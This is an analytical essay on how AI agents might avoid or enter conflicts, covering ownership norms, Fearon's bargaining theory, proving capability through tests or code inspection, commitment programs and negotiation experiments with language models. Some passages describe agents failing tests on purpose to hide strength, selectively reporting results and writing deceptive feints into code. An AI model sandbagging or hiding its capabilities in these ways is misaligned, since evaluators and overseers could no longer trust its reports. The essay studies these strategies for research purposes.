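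Agents may also have less reason to show restraint when they know an interaction is about to end. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. A game ended at the first attack. When two agents did not know how many rounds there would be, 65% of games ended in an attack. When they knew there would be ten rounds, every game did. Letting agents exchange messages in games of unknown length reduced the figure to 42.5%.

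But the worst outcome in this game was to do nothing while the other agent attacked, so an agent that expected an attack did better to attack too. This differs from a hawk-dove game, in which an intruder that expects the owner to fight does better to retreat, even in the last round. A known ending would undermine the ownership rule only if it changed the value of the resource (V) or the harm from losing a fight (C), for example because a defeated agent had no later tasks to lose.

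Taking turns depends more on the future, because an agent gives something up now for a later turn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which two players wanted to make the same choice but preferred different options. People usually alternated, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, chose its own favourite every round. A queue avoids this problem by enforcing the order of turns.

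### Norms learned from human text

Language models learn from text in which people usually respect possession, so they may start with a shared expectation that owners win. That expectation would make it easier for them to choose between the owner rule and the intruder rule. Shared preferences can also make it easier for agents to agree in the naming game. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, every group settled on the letter A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start.

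However, a model told about a norm may exploit it. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, tested three models in a game where two players each decide whether to help produce a shared benefit. Subtracting 1.5 from every payoff turns it into a hawk-dove game with V = 1.5 and C = 4.5, in which refusing to help is the same as escalating. The researchers told each model what percentage of its community thought helping was good, and ran each version 1,000 times.

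The models generally helped less as community support for helping rose, apparently because they predicted that the other player would help anyway. This trend reversed when the prompt described the user as also caring about conforming to the community and being consistent.

An ownership rule gives such a model less to exploit. If the model learns that owners usually fight back, it does better as an intruder by retreating whenever V is less than C, even if it has no preference for conforming. But if it learns that a particular owner usually gives way, it has a reason to take the resource. The game that Klingborg and colleagues used had no owner, so their results do not show whether models would treat these two kinds of owner differently.

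## Revealing capability before a conflict between AI agents

A possession rule can settle a contest between AI agents without either learning which is stronger. The agents could instead find this out before they fight. Animals have to judge strength from displays that rivals may fake or from the first rounds of the fight, but software might be able to prove its strength in advance.

The argument for revealing capability before a conflict comes from research on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since both would be better off reaching the same outcome without the losses. Suppose two agents contest a resource worth 100. The stronger would win 70% of fights, and each agent loses 20 by fighting, whether or not it wins. (In the hawk-dove game, only the loser is harmed.) Fighting is worth 70 − 20 = 50 on average to the stronger agent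 and 30 − 20 = 10 to the weaker. Any division that gives the stronger agent between 50 and 90 is therefore better for both than fighting.

More generally, suppose one side would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would do damage worth c₁ to that side and c₂ to the other, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides would then prefer a settlement to a fight if it gives the first side a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. This range has width c₁ + c₂, so more destructive fights leave more room for a settlement.

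Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide whatever they are contesting. Some resources can go to only one side, but Fearon points out that rivals can often get around this by paying compensation, taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. An agent that gives up a machine, for example, could receive computing time elsewhere.

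### Why the two sides may still fight

No settlement will satisfy both sides if they disagree too much about who would win. For example, if each is certain of winning, each expects 80 from a fight and will accept nothing less. With these costs, a settlement is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140%.

Agents may also fight when a settlement is possible. Suppose agent A makes one final offer to agent B without knowing whether B would win 30% or 70% of fights. A weak B would accept 10, but a strong B would need at least 50. If A offers 50, it avoids a fight and keeps 50. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when B is weak but averages 10 when B is strong and fights. A does better by offering 10 whenever it thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong. If B is strong, they fight, and A averages 10 while B averages 50, a total of 60 instead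 of the 100 they could have split by settling.

B can't prevent this just by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff estimated a 50% chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies, but Fearon argues that Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces. B may also want to hide its strength. States, for example, keep their war plans secret because an enemy that knows them can fight better.

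### Test results and open code

An agent could prove some of its strength by letting its rival set it a task and watch. Success would show that the agent can do the task under those conditions, but an agent can also fail a task it is able to do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports that a small model from the company Mistral scored 40.2% on a test of understanding programs, and 79.7% when the prompt had it reason step by step. A rival that used only the first prompt would have badly underestimated the model. Strength in a real conflict also depends on tools, computing power and the number of copies an agent can run, all of which may change after the test.

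An agent that runs its own tests can choose which results to show. If it succeeds in 20% of attempts and makes ten in private, it has an 89% chance of at least one success. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender that publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more, and the sender could gain by selecting results, the sender persuades less well than if it could commit to running no others. A rival can avoid this problem by choosing the test and watching every attempt.

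An agent can fail a test on purpose even when others are watching. Looking weak usually gets it a worse offer, so the agent benefits only if it gains something else, such as surprise. In the example, a strong B averages 50 by fighting. If A thought B was weak and prepared less, raising B's chance of winning to 90%, B would average 70. Tests are therefore better evidence of strength an agent wants to show than of limits it claims to have.

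Agents could also let others inspect their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the programs' own names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

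In another experiment, each agent wrote a new program after reading its opponent's previous one. Agents instructed to deceive wrote feints into their code, but did not score much higher than their opponents. These short programs were much easier to interpret than the vast number of numerical weights on which a neural network's behaviour depends. Knowing what an agent intends to do also does not reveal whether it would win a fight.

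Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing this code was so difficult that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. Glass instead had players write their strategies in plain language. A language model read both players' documents and decided whether the player in control would share a sum of money or take it all. Of nine strategies, the one that always took all the money came last, because only the strategy that always shared would share with it.

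In Glass's game, the model applies the documents exactly as written, so players cannot show one strategy and follow another. Real agents would have to prove that the strategy or code they showed was the one that controlled them.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

An inspection that proves an agent's strength may also expose its weaknesses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war, one of which has a weak point that an inspector would discover.

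The same problem could arise between agents A and B. Suppose a strong B has a security flaw in one of two places. If A attacks the right place, A gains 10 and B loses 15. If A attacks the wrong one, A loses 15. Without an inspection, A would have to guess and would lose 2.5 on average, so it would not attack either place. An inspection would show A where the flaw is. A would then offer B 50, which is what B could get by fighting, and exploit the flaw, leaving B with 35. B therefore refuses the inspection, and the two fight.

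AI agents can often avoid a conflict if they have the option to prove their strength beforehand. Strong agents reveal their strength, and rivals correctly infer that those who stay silent are weak. But if proving their strength would also expose a flaw, strong agents may stay silent too.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each agent submits a program that examines the other's program before deciding what to reveal and how to act. B's program could reveal B's strength only if A's program will offer 60 and not exploit the flaw. A would then keep 40 instead of averaging 10 from a fight, and B would get 60 instead of 50. If A submitted any other program, B's would reveal nothing and punish A.

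They prove that such programs can support, as an equilibrium, any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect if the others punished it. This includes efficient outcomes, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The proof assumes that:

- agents can withhold private information but cannot fake it;
- they start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible type of opponent is;
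- their programs can respond to each other and bind the agents to what they decide;
- the programs can punish an agent that deviates, without revealing private information to it;
- all agents can observe a random signal that they trust.

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents will reach it. If A's program demands 45 and B's demands 60, they will punish each other, although both agents would prefer either division to a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and Clifton worked, later published a more general account of bargaining with commitments, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. That model does not imply that agents will play an equilibrium at all.

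The programs in the proof are also fragile because they cooperate only with the exact programs they expect. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a second version that runs the other program to see what it would do. Two such programs could keep simulating each other forever, so each has a small probability, ε, of cooperating unconditionally. An opponent can exploit this, but its average gain is at most

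u × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1],

where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 100 and ε is 1%, the limit is about 2.

An agent that shows its program to another agent could reveal private information stored in the code. To avoid this, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both agree to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

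DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that AI systems could not yet do what their result requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different developers' commitment systems may be incompatible. Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), treat conditional disclosure as a promising research direction. They note that an AI system might credibly commit to erasing what it learned, which people cannot do, but they found no practical applications yet in which agents read each other's code to establish trust.

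### Simulating the fight instead

Agents that know their chances of winning a fight could replace it with a lottery. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes two parties that would go to war over territory but instead commit to a lottery with the same odds of winning. In the original example, the agents average 70 and 30 from a lottery that the stronger one wins 70% of the time, compared with 50 and 10 from fighting. A lottery also works when the agents cannot divide the resource.

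The agents could agree to simulate the conflict, either to determine the odds or to pick the winner. However, the simulation would be only as accurate as the information they put into it, and they would still have the same reasons to exaggerate or hide their strength.

A lottery also requires the loser to accept the result. If the stronger agent loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting but averages 50 by fighting. Even the weaker agent averages 10 by fighting. The ownership rule avoids this problem when V is below C, but a lottery over a resource worth fighting for needs some way to make the loser comply.

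Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause conflict even when both sides know everything. Suppose the stronger agent will soon get more computers and be certain to win any later fight. It could then demand all 100, whatever it had promised. The weaker agent expects to get nothing if it waits and an average of 10 if it fights now, so it fights. In Fearon's view, states fight preventive wars because a rising rival cannot commit to keeping today's bargain, not simply because it is becoming stronger.

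Tools that bind agents to peaceful agreements can also bind them to threats. If the stronger agent in the original example can prove that its code will reject anything below 85, the weaker agent's best option is to accept 15. But if the weaker agent has already bound itself to reject anything below 45, they fight. Hammond and colleagues warn that credible commitments could make extortion easier and lead agents to race to commit first. They recommend limiting which commitments AI systems can make and keeping people involved where the stakes are high.

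Agents could also simulate their whole encounter together, including the decision to run further simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows that this is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly with an uncertain end. Joint simulation could therefore support cooperation in a single encounter, but also outcomes worse than any equilibrium of the original game. The paper predicts that agents would usually benefit in practice, because each would have to choose to take part.

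Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* identifies two obstacles to all these methods: adopting them may be risky while AI systems are competing for power, and credible disclosure and commitment may be too computationally difficult. These methods also wouldn't be enough to stop agents that value conflict for its own sake.

### What negotiating agents do with more information

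*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten language models negotiate when they know more about the other side. It used three settings. In the first, two agents bargained over the price of one item. In the second, two agents traded quantities of different goods. In the third, three buyers and three sellers submitted prices simultaneously in an auction. Both sides in each negotiation ran on the same model.

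*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) notes that bargaining agents normally don't know whether any price would suit both sides. In the partial-information condition, they learned only whether such a price existed, while traders and bidders learned how others ranked. With full information, all of them learned everyone's exact values or costs. The table shows some of the results. A balance score of 1 means an equal split, and 0.36 means a 90–10 split.

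| Setting and model | Measure | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, GPT-5.1, four messages | Reached agreement | 70% | 93% |
| | Balance of agreements | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Bargaining, Grok 4.7, six messages | Reached agreement | 80% | 100% |
| | Balance of agreements | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Trade in two goods, GPT-6 Sol | Share of possible gains | 98% | 91% |
| Trade in two goods, Claude Sonnet 5 | Share of possible gains | 72% | 86% |
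| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | Share of possible gains | 95% | 64% |

In bargaining, full information helped these two models agree, as we would expect from Fearon's argument, but one side took most of the gains. The side that made the first offer often had the advantage. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange only one offer and one reply, sellers took 97% of the gains if they made the offer and 0.4% if they replied. Several models reached more equal agreements when conversations were longer, and with six messages, seven of the ten models did better overall with full information.

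In the auction, full information led sellers in every model to ask for more above their costs, and buyers in nearly every model to offer less relative to what the item was worth to them. Because they could not revise their prices, many of them missed trades that would have benefited both sides. A side that knows the range of possible settlements also knows how much it can demand. In the example with the 70% chance of winning, full information leaves the two agents with 40 points to argue over.

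Models may be less likely than people to let such arguments prevent a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites research in which language models were more inclined than people to agree, which made bargaining more efficient but potentially less equal.

Erdogan and colleagues put true information in the prompts, so agents did not have to decide whether to believe it. An agent that failed to reach a deal went without one, whereas in a conflict it might be attacked. The incentive to demand more would still exist in a conflict. Hammond and colleagues argue that more capable AI may not solve bargaining problems by default, because these problems come from agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

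Who receives the information may matter as much as how much is shared. Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator that proposed the trade with the greatest total gain, which both agents then had to accept. In markets where agents negotiating directly did better with only rankings than with full information, a mediator with full information produced nearly the best possible results. Agents that need to prove their strength might therefore do better to reveal it to a neutral program that proposes a settlement than to each other.
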